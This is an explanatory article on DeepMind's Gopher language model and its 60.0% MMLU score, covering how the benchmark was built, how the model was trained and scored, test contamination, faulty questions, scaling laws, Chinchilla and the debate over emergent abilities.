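# Gopher's 60% on the MMLU exam benchmark (December 2021)

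## The MMLU test and the Gopher model

The London company DeepMind announced Gopher on 8 December 2021. Gopher is a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reported that it averaged 60.0% accuracy on Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had set the standard for large language models a year earlier, had scored 43.9%, and the usual estimate for human experts is 89.8%.

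### The test

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, when models were quickly surpassing existing benchmarks. GLUE, a collection of language tasks, appeared in 2018, and the top models passed human performance on it within a year. They did the same on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about the same time. Both mostly measure linguistic skill, and the commonsense benchmarks of the period tested abilities that almost every child has. But developers train these models on text that includes all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, much of it specialised. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to know how much of that material a model could use.

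Graduate and undergraduate students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. These included practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination, questions for undergraduate courses, and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law, and some appear at more than one level. The high school psychology questions resemble those in Advanced Placement exams, while the professional psychology questions draw on practice material for the psychologists' licensing exam. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a "no salesmen" sign, drives up to a house and sets off an explosive charge buried in the driveway. The candidate must decide whether the salesman can recover damages, and on what ground.

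Five questions in each subject serve as worked examples, another 1,540 are for tuning, and 14,079 are for the test itself, with at least 100 per subject. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately included no large training set. They argued that people learn law mostly by reading and listening, and that nobody could learn it from practice tests alone because fewer than 5,000 multistate bar exam questions are available. In their view, a model should likewise acquire its knowledge from general text before taking the test.

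That is why the standard way to take the test is "few-shot", a term used in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. The tester puts a few solved examples into the prompt, adds the question, and leaves the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that training adjusts) unchanged. Using five examples makes the test five-shot. The examples show the model what form an answer takes, but they can teach it hardly any of the subject being tested, such as chemistry.

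Hendrycks and colleagues thought it unclear whether "simply scaling up existing language models will solve the test", partly because a tenfold increase in model size seemed to require about five times as much data, and far less text exists on esoteric subjects than on everyday ones. Gopher, a larger model of broadly the same kind as GPT-3, provided early evidence on whether scaling would be enough.

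### What the earlier scores measure

Most of these subjects are unfamiliar to most people. Random guessing gives 25%, and workers without special training, whom Hendrycks and colleagues recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace for small online jobs, scored only 34.5%.

GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9% with five examples in the prompt and about 37.7% with none. Three smaller versions, the largest with 13 billion parameters, scored between 24.9% and 26.0% even with examples, about the same as random guessing. The full model's scores varied widely by subject, with 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry.

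The highest earlier score was 48.9%, from UnifiedQA, a much smaller system with 11 billion parameters. Its developers had fine-tuned it, meaning that they had trained it further, on existing sets of questions and answers. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it no extra training for MMLU. Because it produces an answer in words, they counted it as choosing whichever option overlapped most with its output. Gopher's margin over the previous best was therefore 11.1 percentage points, and the more often quoted 16.1 points is its margin over GPT-3. A caption in the Gopher paper gives the improvement over earlier supervised models as more than 30%, but the relative gain over UnifiedQA is 23%. Only the gain over GPT-3, at 37%, exceeds 30%.

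No group of experts ever sat the test, so the expert score is an estimate. Where results existed for the exams that supplied the questions, Hendrycks and colleagues used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile. For the medical licensing exam, the source of the professional medicine questions, that is around 87%. Where they found no such results, they made what they called "an educated guess". The subject-by-subject estimates that Rae and colleagues reprint suggest a fair amount of guessing, since 54 of the 57 are multiples of five between 80 and 95. The average of 89.8% thus describes an imaginary panel of strong candidates, each answering only in their own field. Gopher was clearly far below such a panel, but the size of the gap depends on how accurate the guesses are.

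### Gopher and its training text

Gopher works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. The probability of a whole passage is then the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens that come next in the training text receive higher probabilities. The procedure is not specific to exams. The model processes an exam question in a prompt like any other text to continue, and the testers determine its choice from the probabilities it gives to the four options.

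Gopher is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models of the period, with 80 layers and 280 billion parameters. It can take in 2,048 tokens at a time. DeepMind trained it on 300 billion tokens, the same number OpenAI used for GPT-3. The two models have different vocabularies, but on ordinary prose a GPT-3 token covers only a few percent more text than a Gopher token, so the amounts of training text are close to equal.

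The tokens came from MassiveText, a collection of about 10.5 terabytes of almost entirely English text that DeepMind assembled in 2020. Training used only 12.8% of it, and did not draw on the parts in proportion to their size:

| Part of MassiveText | Size | Tokens available | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (DeepMind's own selection of web pages) | 1.9 TB | 506 billion | 48% |
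| Books | 2.1 TB | 560 billion | 27% |
| C4 (an existing web dataset) | 0.75 TB | 182 billion | 10% |
| News | 2.7 TB | 676 billion | 10% |
| GitHub (computer code) | 3.1 TB | 422 billion | 3% |
| Wikipedia | 0.001 TB | 4 billion | 2% |

Code takes up the most disk space but has nearly the smallest share in training. Wikipedia is so small that a 2% share means training on it more than once. Rae and colleagues fixed these two shares in advance. They chose the rest by training models on seven different mixtures and comparing how well each model predicted four sets of held-out text, none of which was MMLU. The mixture still looks favourable to an exam in academic subjects. Books have a 27% share, against 16% for GPT-3, and four of the six web domains that contribute most to MassiveWeb are academic or scientific, though Rae and colleagues did not set out to favour such domains.

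DeepMind filtered the text in several rounds before training. It removed non-English text from the whole collection, and near-duplicate documents from every part except Wikipedia and GitHub. Two documents counted as near-duplicates if more than 80% of the distinct 13-word sequences in the pair appeared in both, and one of them was then removed. DeepMind also applied simple quality rules to MassiveWeb. For example, a page had to contain between 50 and 100,000 words and at least two of eight very common English words, such as "the" and "with", and pages with too many repeated lines or phrases were removed. In trials with a model of 1.4 billion parameters, the quality rules and the removal of duplicates each clearly improved the model's predictions.

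The last filter removed training documents that closely resembled the text of certain benchmarks. It did not cover MMLU, which Rae and colleagues counted among the tests that came after their dataset, so some of the questions may have been in Gopher's training text. Hendrycks and colleagues had looked for signs of memorisation in GPT-3 and found none. They also noted that most of their sources print questions and answers on separate pages. The problem has grown since. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) classed 13.8% of MMLU questions as contaminated after a search of the web, and found that rewording questions lowered the scores of six much newer models by 7.0 points on average. Neither number can be applied to Gopher, because the web pages it was trained on date from November 2020 at the latest.

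DeepMind trained five smaller models alongside Gopher, with 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion parameters. Rae and colleagues call the six models the Gopher family. Comparing Gopher with GPT-3 cannot separate the effect of size from that of data, because the two models differ in both. All the models in the Gopher family were trained on the same dataset for the same number of tokens, so differences in their scores result from size and the additional computation it requires. The control is good but imperfect, because learning rates and batch sizes changed with scale, and the family has no model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, a jump of almost forty times.

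To save memory, DeepMind stored Gopher's parameters in a low-precision number format. Later analysis showed that many of the adjustments made during training were too small for this format to record, which hurt the model's performance. Training the model again was too expensive, so the 60.0% comes from a single run.

### Training date and compute

The paper's model card, a standard summary of a model's properties, dates Gopher to December 2020. According to an appendix, DeepMind trained it for 920 hours, or about 38 days, in November and December 2020, on 4,096 of Google's TPUv3 chips in a data centre in Georgia. The model was a year old when DeepMind announced it. It already existed but was unpublished when forecasters on the Hypermind platform predicted MMLU scores in the summer of 2021.

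How much computation went into it can be worked out on the back of an envelope. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the rule. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token on the way forward through the network, and working out the adjustments on the way back costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

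- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ operations
- GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

Gopher and GPT-3 were trained on the same number of tokens, so Gopher's training took 1.6 times as much computation, which matches the ratio of their sizes. Brown and colleagues calculated 3.14 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 in the same way, using a slightly smaller parameter count.

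Appendix F of the Gopher paper has a higher number, 6.31 × 10²³. Most of the difference comes from recomputation. The chips could not hold all the intermediate results of the forward pass, so the system discarded many and recomputed them when needed, which added a third to the work. Without that third, the figure is about 4.7 × 10²³, some 6% below the rule of thumb. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues recalculated Gopher's training computation as 5.76 × 10²³ in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper on Chinchilla, the model that took the MMLU record from Gopher in March 2022. They also checked the rule against a detailed count for six smaller models and found that it was never off by more than about 10%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 5.46 × 10²³, which is exactly what the rule gives for 325 billion tokens instead of 300 billion.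 By any of these counts, Gopher took between one and a half and two times the computation of GPT-3. That increase was modest compared with the one for GPT-3, which had used roughly ten times as much computation as the models before it.

### The release

DeepMind published the Gopher paper on 8 December 2021 alongside two others, one classifying the ethical and social risks of language models and one describing RETRO, a design that looks up passages in a large database as it predicts. In the announcement, *Language modelling at scale*, Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) singled out MMLU as a test on which Gopher had advanced significantly towards expert performance.

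The broader claim was that Gopher beat the best published language model on 100 of the 124 tasks that allowed a comparison. This claim overlaps with the MMLU result because each of the 57 MMLU subjects counts as a task. Gopher improved on GPT-3 in 55 of them, which is more than half of the 100 improvements.

Gopher was not the largest model of its day. Microsoft and Nvidia had announced one with 530 billion parameters a couple of months before. Kahn (2021), in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*, a *Fortune* report from the day of the release, mentioned systems from Google and Alibaba with more than a trillion. Kahn also reported that DeepMind had no plans to sell access to Gopher. The model card restricts the model to DeepMind's own researchers, so nobody outside the company could run MMLU on it and check the score.

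## How the 60% was computed and what it contains

### From probabilities to an answer

Rae and colleagues gave Gopher a prompt that ended in an unanswered MMLU question. They then looked at the probability it assigned to each of the four answer letters, rather than having it write out an answer. Their example prompt, from high school macroeconomics, includes one solved question for brevity, but the actual test used five.

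The prompt opens with a line about a "highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI" that answers multiple-choice questions on the subject. A language model continues a text in keeping with its beginning, so this line should make correct answers more likely. The solved example comes next. It contains a question about what best describes supply-side fiscal policy, four options and the answer, which is (C), lower taxes on research and development of new technology.

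The new question is which exchange in the circular flow model is the most direct. The model is a textbook picture of an economy in which households sell labour and other resources to firms and buy goods from them. Three options mix up what each side supplies or receives, such as (A), in which households provide goods in return for wages. The right answer is (D), in which firms supply goods to households in exchange for revenues. The prompt ends with "Answer:".

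Of all the possible continuations at that point, the testers looked at only four, " (A)", " (B)", " (C)" and " (D)", and took the most probable as Gopher's choice:

choice = the letter k among A, B, C and D with the highest P(" (k)" | prompt)

A correct choice earned one point, however small its lead over the other letters. If the correct answer was (D), a probability of 30% on (D), 20% on each of the other letters and 10% on all other text would have earned Gopher the same point as 99% on (D). Gopher also could not leave a question blank.

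GPT-3 had been tested in nearly the same way. Its prompts opened with a plainer line, and its solved examples gave only the letter of the answer, while Gopher's also repeated the text of the option. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 often scored about the same under different formats, so these details probably explain little of Gopher's lead.

Rae and colleagues scored most of their tests this way because estimating the probability of text is what a language model does most directly. The 60.0% therefore measures only how often Gopher gave the right option a higher probability than the other three. Gopher predicted the letter of the answer without writing any explanation or working, even for mathematics problems with several steps.

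Because each question has four options, guessing also produces some correct answers. If a candidate knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 60% then corresponds to knowing about 47% of the answers, GPT-3's 43.9% to knowing 25%, and the expert estimate of 89.8% to knowing 86%. Real candidates can often rule out an option or two, so these shares are only a rough guide to knowledge.

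### Strong and weak subjects

Gopher's scores ranged from 84.2% in world religions to 23.7% in high school mathematics:

| Subject | Questions | Gopher's score |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 171 | 84.2% |
| Sociology | 201 | 84.1% |
| Marketing | 234 | 83.3% |
| High school psychology | 545 | 81.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 783 | 75.7% |
| Professional psychology | 612 | 68.1% |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 64.0% |
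| Virology | 166 | 47.0% |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 44.5% |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | 40.2% |
| College mathematics | 100 | 37.0% |
| Elementary mathematics | 378 | 33.6% |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 25.0% |
| High school mathematics | 270 | 23.7% |

Few subject scores were close to the average. Gopher scored 60% or more in 36 subjects, between 50% and 60% in three, and less than 50% in 18. Of the 18 weak subjects, 14 rely heavily on calculation or formal methods, such as physics, chemistry, accounting and formal logic. The other four are professional law, moral scenarios, virology and global facts, which covers statistics such as poverty rates. In abstract algebra and high school mathematics Gopher did no better than random guessing.

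Small differences between subjects, such as those among the top three, mean little because chance alone can move a score on 100 questions by eight to ten points in either direction. For the whole test, the margin is about 0.8 points. Gopher scored 13 points higher on college mathematics than on high school mathematics, a gap too large to dismiss as noise. GPT-3 similarly scored 35.0% in college mathematics and 29.9% in elementary mathematics, and Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that it acquired knowledge "quite unlike humans".

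### Calibration

The score leaves out how confident the model was in each answer, as measured by the probability it assigned. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues had found GPT-3 poorly calibrated. Its average confidence in a subject differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points without examples, and by up to 14 with them. When asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, it chose 23, the number of pairs, instead of 46, with 97.5% confidence.

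Rae and colleagues plotted Gopher's confidence against its accuracy, with one point per subject, and described the model as well calibrated. This makes the weak scores less troublesome, because a user who could see the probabilities would have some warning that Gopher's answers in abstract algebra were close to guesses.

But a chart of subject averages can hide poor calibration on individual questions. If Gopher gave half its answers in a subject with 90% confidence and half with 50%, and got 70% of each half right, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, even though its confidence in an answer would not help predict whether that answer was right. Rae and colleagues give no summary number for calibration on individual questions.

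### Two ways to average

The Gopher paper describes 60.0% as the average accuracy over 57 tasks, which suggests that every subject counts equally. But the equally weighted average of the 57 subject scores is 60.6% (3,454.9 / 57).

Weighting each subject by its number of questions produces the published figure. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, list the size of every subject, 14,042 questions in all, slightly fewer than the 14,079 in the original description of the test. In professional law, 44.5% of 1,534 questions is about 683 correct answers. In high school psychology, 81.8% of 545 is about 446. The same calculation for all 57 subjects gives the total:

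- Plain mean of the subjects: 3,454.9 ÷ 57 ≈ 60.6%
- Share of all questions answered correctly: about 8,430 ÷ 14,042 ≈ 60.0%

Professional law accounts for much of the difference. It makes up 10.9% of the questions but would count for only 1.8% of the score if all subjects were weighted equally. Without it, Gopher would have scored 61.9%. Moral scenarios, which makes up another 6.4%, also lowers the score. Gopher's median subject score was 66.4%, so the 60% understates how it did in a typical subject.

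Hendrycks and colleagues label their results "average weighted accuracy", so the 43.9% for GPT-3 is the same kind of average as Gopher's 60%. DeepMind's comparison of the two models is therefore sound, although its description is imprecise.

### The distance to experts

According to the paper's appendix, Gopher "almost halves" the gap between GPT-3 and human experts. That gap was 45.9 points (89.8 − 43.9), and Gopher closed 16.1 of them, or 35%. Halving the gap would have required a score of nearly 67%.

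The phrase better fits the comparison in the accompanying chart, which uses a scale from the 34.5% scored by untrained online workers to the 89.8% scored by experts. GPT-3 is 17% of the way along this scale and Gopher is 46%, almost half.

### Leaked questions

DeepMind did not apply its filter against leaked test text to MMLU. It said the benchmark came after MassiveText, which Rae and colleagues date to November 2020. But Hendrycks and colleagues had published MMLU in September 2020, and the questions were older still.

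The filter would probably have caught little anyway. It used the same threshold that was used to remove near-duplicates, an overlap of more than 80% in 13-word sequences. A 60-word question contains 48 such sequences, and a 1,000-word web page contains 988, so even a page containing the whole question would overlap by only about 5%.

DeepMind's defence was partly practical, since new benchmarks appear all the time and training a new model for each would be expensive. Rae and colleagues also argued that findings which hold across many tests are robust even if some tests have leaked, and warned readers about possible leakage. Their argument is a reasonable defence of the claim that Gopher was better than its predecessors, but it offers less support for any single score, such as 60.0%.

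DeepMind did not release MassiveText, so outsiders have to use similar collections to estimate how much of MMLU leaked into it. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched the Pile, a public collection from 2020 with about as much text as Gopher was trained on. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and counted it as contaminated if at least 80% of the pieces appeared in the Pile. By this measure, 13.2% of the 1,000 MMLU questions they checked were contaminated. Across all the benchmarks they tested, nearly three quarters of the contaminated entries in the Pile appeared together with the correct answer.

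Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, used a search engine to find MMLU questions with their answers, then checked whether Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, had indexed the pages. They put the contaminated share at 8.7% for 2017 to 2020 and 29.1% for searches reaching to October 2023. A plausible guess for Gopher is therefore about one question in ten.

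Leakage seems to improve models' answers on MMLU only slightly. Li and colleagues compared several later models' scores on clean and contaminated questions. LLaMA 65B, a Meta model with an MMLU score near Gopher's, answered 63.2% of the clean questions correctly and 62.8% of those that had leaked with their answers. Its successor, Llama 2 70B, scored 67.6% and 70.9%. Meta's own analysis found a clear benefit for Llama 2 only in the humanities, of 9.8 points.

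If 13.2% of the questions had leaked and Gopher did ten points better on them, leakage added about 1.3 points to its score. Even if Gopher answered every leaked question correctly from memory, its score on the rest would be 53.9%, still above the previous record of 48.9%.

Leakage also doesn't explain which subjects Gopher was good at. In its more recent web search, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* found that contamination was most common in science, technology and mathematics, at 18.1%, and least common in the humanities, at 10.3%. Most of Gopher's weakest subjects were in the first group.

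Searches for exact wording miss paraphrases, so the true shares could be higher. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists MMLU questions that matched training text only when the search allowed for different wording, including one on the most common causes of food-borne illness in the United States and Europe. Whether such a match is a leak is debatable, because MMLU is meant to measure what a model has learned from general text, which includes passages about food poisoning.

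### Faulty questions

Some MMLU questions are unclear or have the wrong answer in the key. Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. Unclear questions make up 2.47% of the test, questions with more than one correct answer 1.54%, and questions with a wrong key 1.42%. The other faulty questions have unclear options or no correct answer. The experts did not always agree about what counts as an error, so the estimate is somewhat uncertain.

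Virology has by far the highest share of flawed questions. The experts found fault with 57 of its 100 questions, 33 of them because the key was wrong. One answer in the key says that sending the American army to West Africa is the way to prevent Ebola outbreaks. The best models of 2024 scored only 55% to 60% in virology by the original key, but between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone. Gopher's 47.0% was therefore much closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

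Professional law has a lower error rate, 18 in 100, but its size makes it the largest source of errors. If the sample is representative, the subject contains about 276 faulty questions, or about 30% of all the faulty questions in the test. Most of the faulty questions the experts found there had more than one correct answer. The questions are also based on American law, but this isn't stated.

Errors in the test do not explain Gopher's failure in mathematics. The experts objected to only one of 100 high school mathematics questions, and *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) rechecked the same 100 and found that objection mistaken.

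Later studies have looked for ways to find faulty questions without checking each by hand. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, flagged questions on which models' answers formed unusual patterns. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested its automatic signals on 373 MMLU questions that the experts had labelled, and the signals caught only between two and four of the nine faulty ones.

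The faulty questions have a modest effect on Gopher's overall score. If Gopher did no better than chance on the faulty 6.49%, it answered 62.4% of the sound questions correctly. If it was marked wrong on every faulty question, it answered 64.2% of the sound ones correctly. Leakage would have raised the score instead. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks in *BenchMarker* and found that contaminated questions tended to raise accuracy and badly written ones tended to lower it.

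The errors affect Gopher's lead over GPT-3 less, because both models were tested on the same faulty questions. If they scored equally on those, Gopher's lead on the remaining questions was about 17 points, compared with 16 on the full benchmark.

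## What the score showed about model size

DeepMind also gave the five-shot test to three smaller models of the Gopher family. Their scores were close to chance level in almost every subject:

| Accuracy (%) by number of parameters | 417 million | 1.4 billion | 7.1 billion | 280 billion (Gopher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 25.7 | 27.3 | 29.5 | 60.0 |
| Marketing | 25.2 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 83.3 |
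| High school psychology | 25.9 | 32.5 | 31.4 | 81.8 |
| Professional law | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.5 | 44.5 |
| Elementary mathematics | 26.7 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 33.6 |
| High school mathematics | 27.0 | 24.8 | 23.0 | 23.7 |

Chance moves a score on the whole test by less than a point, so 29.5% is a small but real improvement on guessing. A model would get that score by knowing about 6% of the answers and guessing the rest, while Gopher's score corresponds to knowing about 47%. The smaller models' scores rose by 3.8 points between 417 million and 7.1 billion parameters, a 17-fold increase. At the same rate per doubling of size, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, would have scored about 34% instead of 60%.

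No model in Gopher's family falls within the 39-fold size gap below Gopher, so the score may have risen steadily across that gap or jumped at some point within it. GPT-3's results do not settle which happened, because they also have a gap, between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

### Size against data

Size accounts for almost all of the 30-point gap between the Gopher models with 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, which shared their training text. Gopher's 16-point lead over GPT-3 is harder to explain by size, since Gopher has only 1.6 times as many parameters. If scores in the Gopher family rise evenly with each doubling between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, that difference in size would add about 4 points. DeepMind's training text and methods would then account for the other 12. But if most of the rise happened above 175 billion parameters, size explains more of the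 lead.

Rae and colleagues concluded that scale and dataset both contributed. They pointed to RACE, a set of school reading-comprehension exams. On its high-school part, Gopher scored 71.6%, while their 7.1-billion-parameter model, trained on the same text, scored 30.6%, so the text alone did not produce the result. The evidence that size alone is not enough either is weaker. Megatron-Turing, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, scored only 47.9%, but Hoffmann and colleagues later noted that the RACE prompts for Megatron-Turing and GPT-3 had a different format, so their scores are not comparable with Gopher's.

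### Worse at prediction than expected

Training lowers a model's loss, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the text that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues had found that each doubling of model size cuts loss by the same percentage. This relationship is called a power law, and it forms a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes.

Rae and colleagues plotted loss against model size for their own models. The points from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters lie roughly on a line, but Gopher's loss is clearly above this line on most of the test texts. One of the largest gaps is on Curation Corpus, a collection of article summaries. The models' perplexity on it, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, fell from 13.65 at 417 million parameters to 8.77 at 7.1 billion. Extending the line gives about 5.5 for Gopher, whose actual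 figure was 7.75. The trend held for PG-19, a collection of old books.

Gopher scored far above the trend on exams but fell short of the trend in predicting text. Rae and colleagues suggested that the shortfall arose either because Gopher was under-trained or because the power law breaks down at this size.

### Chinchilla

In March 2022 another DeepMind paper concluded that large language models such as Gopher were under-trained. Hoffmann and colleagues studied how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and tokens. Because computation depends on the product of the two, doubling one means halving the other. They trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division in three ways. All three methods indicated that model size and training data should grow at roughly the same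 rate. With ten times the computation, a developer should make the model about 3.2 times larger and train it on about 3.2 times as much text.

Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. Developers usually lower it gradually, and the final loss is lowest when the decline lasts as long as the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, so the losses they measured partway through a run were higher than if the run had been planned to end there. This made training on less text look less effective than it was, and contributed to their conclusion that extra computation should go mainly into size. In a direct test with 10²¹ operations, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to what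 Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, beat one with 4.7 billion, close to what Kaplan and colleagues had recommended.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the amount of text grows. For Gopher and for Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind trained to test the theory, the formula gives:

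- Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99
- Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Nearly all of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text, so adding parameters could have improved it only slightly. The exact values may be unreliable, since Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, an attempt to replicate the analysis, calls this version of the formula poorly fitted. The main recommendation is better supported. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately added errors to the parameter counts behind the analysis and found that its key results held even when the errors were sizeable.

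By the first of the three methods, a model of Gopher's size needed 5.9 trillion tokens, about twenty times what it got, and 17 times the computation. For the computation that DeepMind actually spent, the best choice was a model with 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. Chinchilla is close to that:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
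| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.6% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects, tied in two and did worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. Some of its lead has other causes. DeepMind had switched to a better training algorithm and kept a high-precision copy of the parameters, and these two changes clearly lowered the loss in a trial with a 680-million-parameter model. DeepMind had also changed how the model splits text into tokens, which helped with mathematics and chemistry.

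A model a quarter of Gopher's size later passed 60% with about the same computation, so the score did not require 280 billion parameters. The comparison within the Gopher family remains valid, but it shows only the effect of size when all the models are trained on 300 billion tokens.

### Was the jump sudden?

In June 2022 *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* used MMLU as an example of an emergent ability, meaning one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer scored no better on MMLU than random guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ scored far above chance. The paper suggested that answering knowledge questions across many subjects might require passing such a threshold.

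In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model adds numbers and gets each digit right 60% of the time. It will get a whole five-digit answer right only 8% of the time. If its accuracy per digit rises to 90%, that figure becomes 59%. Marking only whole answers right or wrong makes steady progress look like a sudden jump. Quanta Magazine reported that when the three researchers looked at the digits in addition problems, the improvement with size was gradual.

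MMLU answers are single letters, so errors cannot compound like this. Each question still has a threshold, because the model gets no credit until the right letter becomes its most probable answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general argument that a hidden score that rises smoothly with the logarithm of size can produce a pass rate that jumps from 0 to 1. But MMLU's 14,000 questions vary widely in difficulty, and there is no obvious reason for them all to cross their thresholds at about the same model size.

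Following models during training gives better evidence. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them at regular intervals. All three stayed at chance on MMLU until their training loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. The turning point therefore depends on how well a model predicts text, and a small model can reach it with enough training. The same turning point appeared when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right answers, which suggests that scoring does not create the whole effect. The value of 2.2 is specific to one dataset and one way of splitting text, so it cannot be applied to Gopher.

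Part of what changes at the turning point may be the ability to connect an answer to its letter. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. On the standard test, in which the model picks a letter, they averaged 25.9%. When the researchers left out the letters and compared the probabilities of the answer texts, the same models averaged 37.5%. They had learned some of the material but could not express it by picking a letter. A larger model, with 13 billion parameters, improved suddenly on the lettered test after about 800 billion tokens, and from then on scored higher with letters than without.

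DeepMind also scored its models on the answer letter they chose, so the 29.5% score of its 7.1-billion-parameter model may well understate what the model had learned about the subjects. If so, some of the rise to 60% came from getting better at the multiple-choice format.

Scores like this are also hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. On one benchmark of science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. That share dropped to 40% when the researchers compared the right answer with the wrong options, and the link weakened further when they scored each answer only as right or wrong. A larger model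 may give more probability to the right answer and also to a tempting wrong one, so a forecaster has to predict both.

Later research has not settled the dispute. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, still show jumps under a different metric. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition that differed only in their random starting point, and found that their results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. A model of a given size could succeed or fail partly by luck. Gopher's 60.0% comes from a single run, but the experiments used a narrow task, and it is unknown whether anything similar happens on MMLU.

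The most plausible explanation is that MMLU scores stay near chance until a model can match answers to letters, and then climb steadily. Only one model in the Gopher family is clearly past that point, so the family's scores appear to jump suddenly.

### Mathematics

Rae and colleagues thought scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in certain kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning, because scores in these areas had changed little with model size. In high school mathematics the largest model did slightly worse than the smallest, and in abstract algebra Gopher scored 25.0%, below the 28.0% of the model with 7.1 billion parameters. Elementary mathematics rose from 26.2% to 33.6%, a much smaller gain than in most subjects. Larger models also did little better on arithmetic and multi-step problems in BIG-bench, another collection of tests.

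Chinchilla scored 31.9% in high school mathematics and 41.5% in elementary mathematics. Better-balanced training helped somewhat, and the new way of splitting text may have helped too. But neither model could write out its working, which is a severe handicap in mathematics.

Increasing a model's size did little for mathematics by itself, but the methods that did help worked only in large models at the time. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its working. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that this technique began to beat ordinary prompting in Google's LaMDA models at around 10²³ training operations, or roughly 100 billion parameters. In the Gopher family, adding explanations to the solved examples helped only the model with 280 billion parameters.

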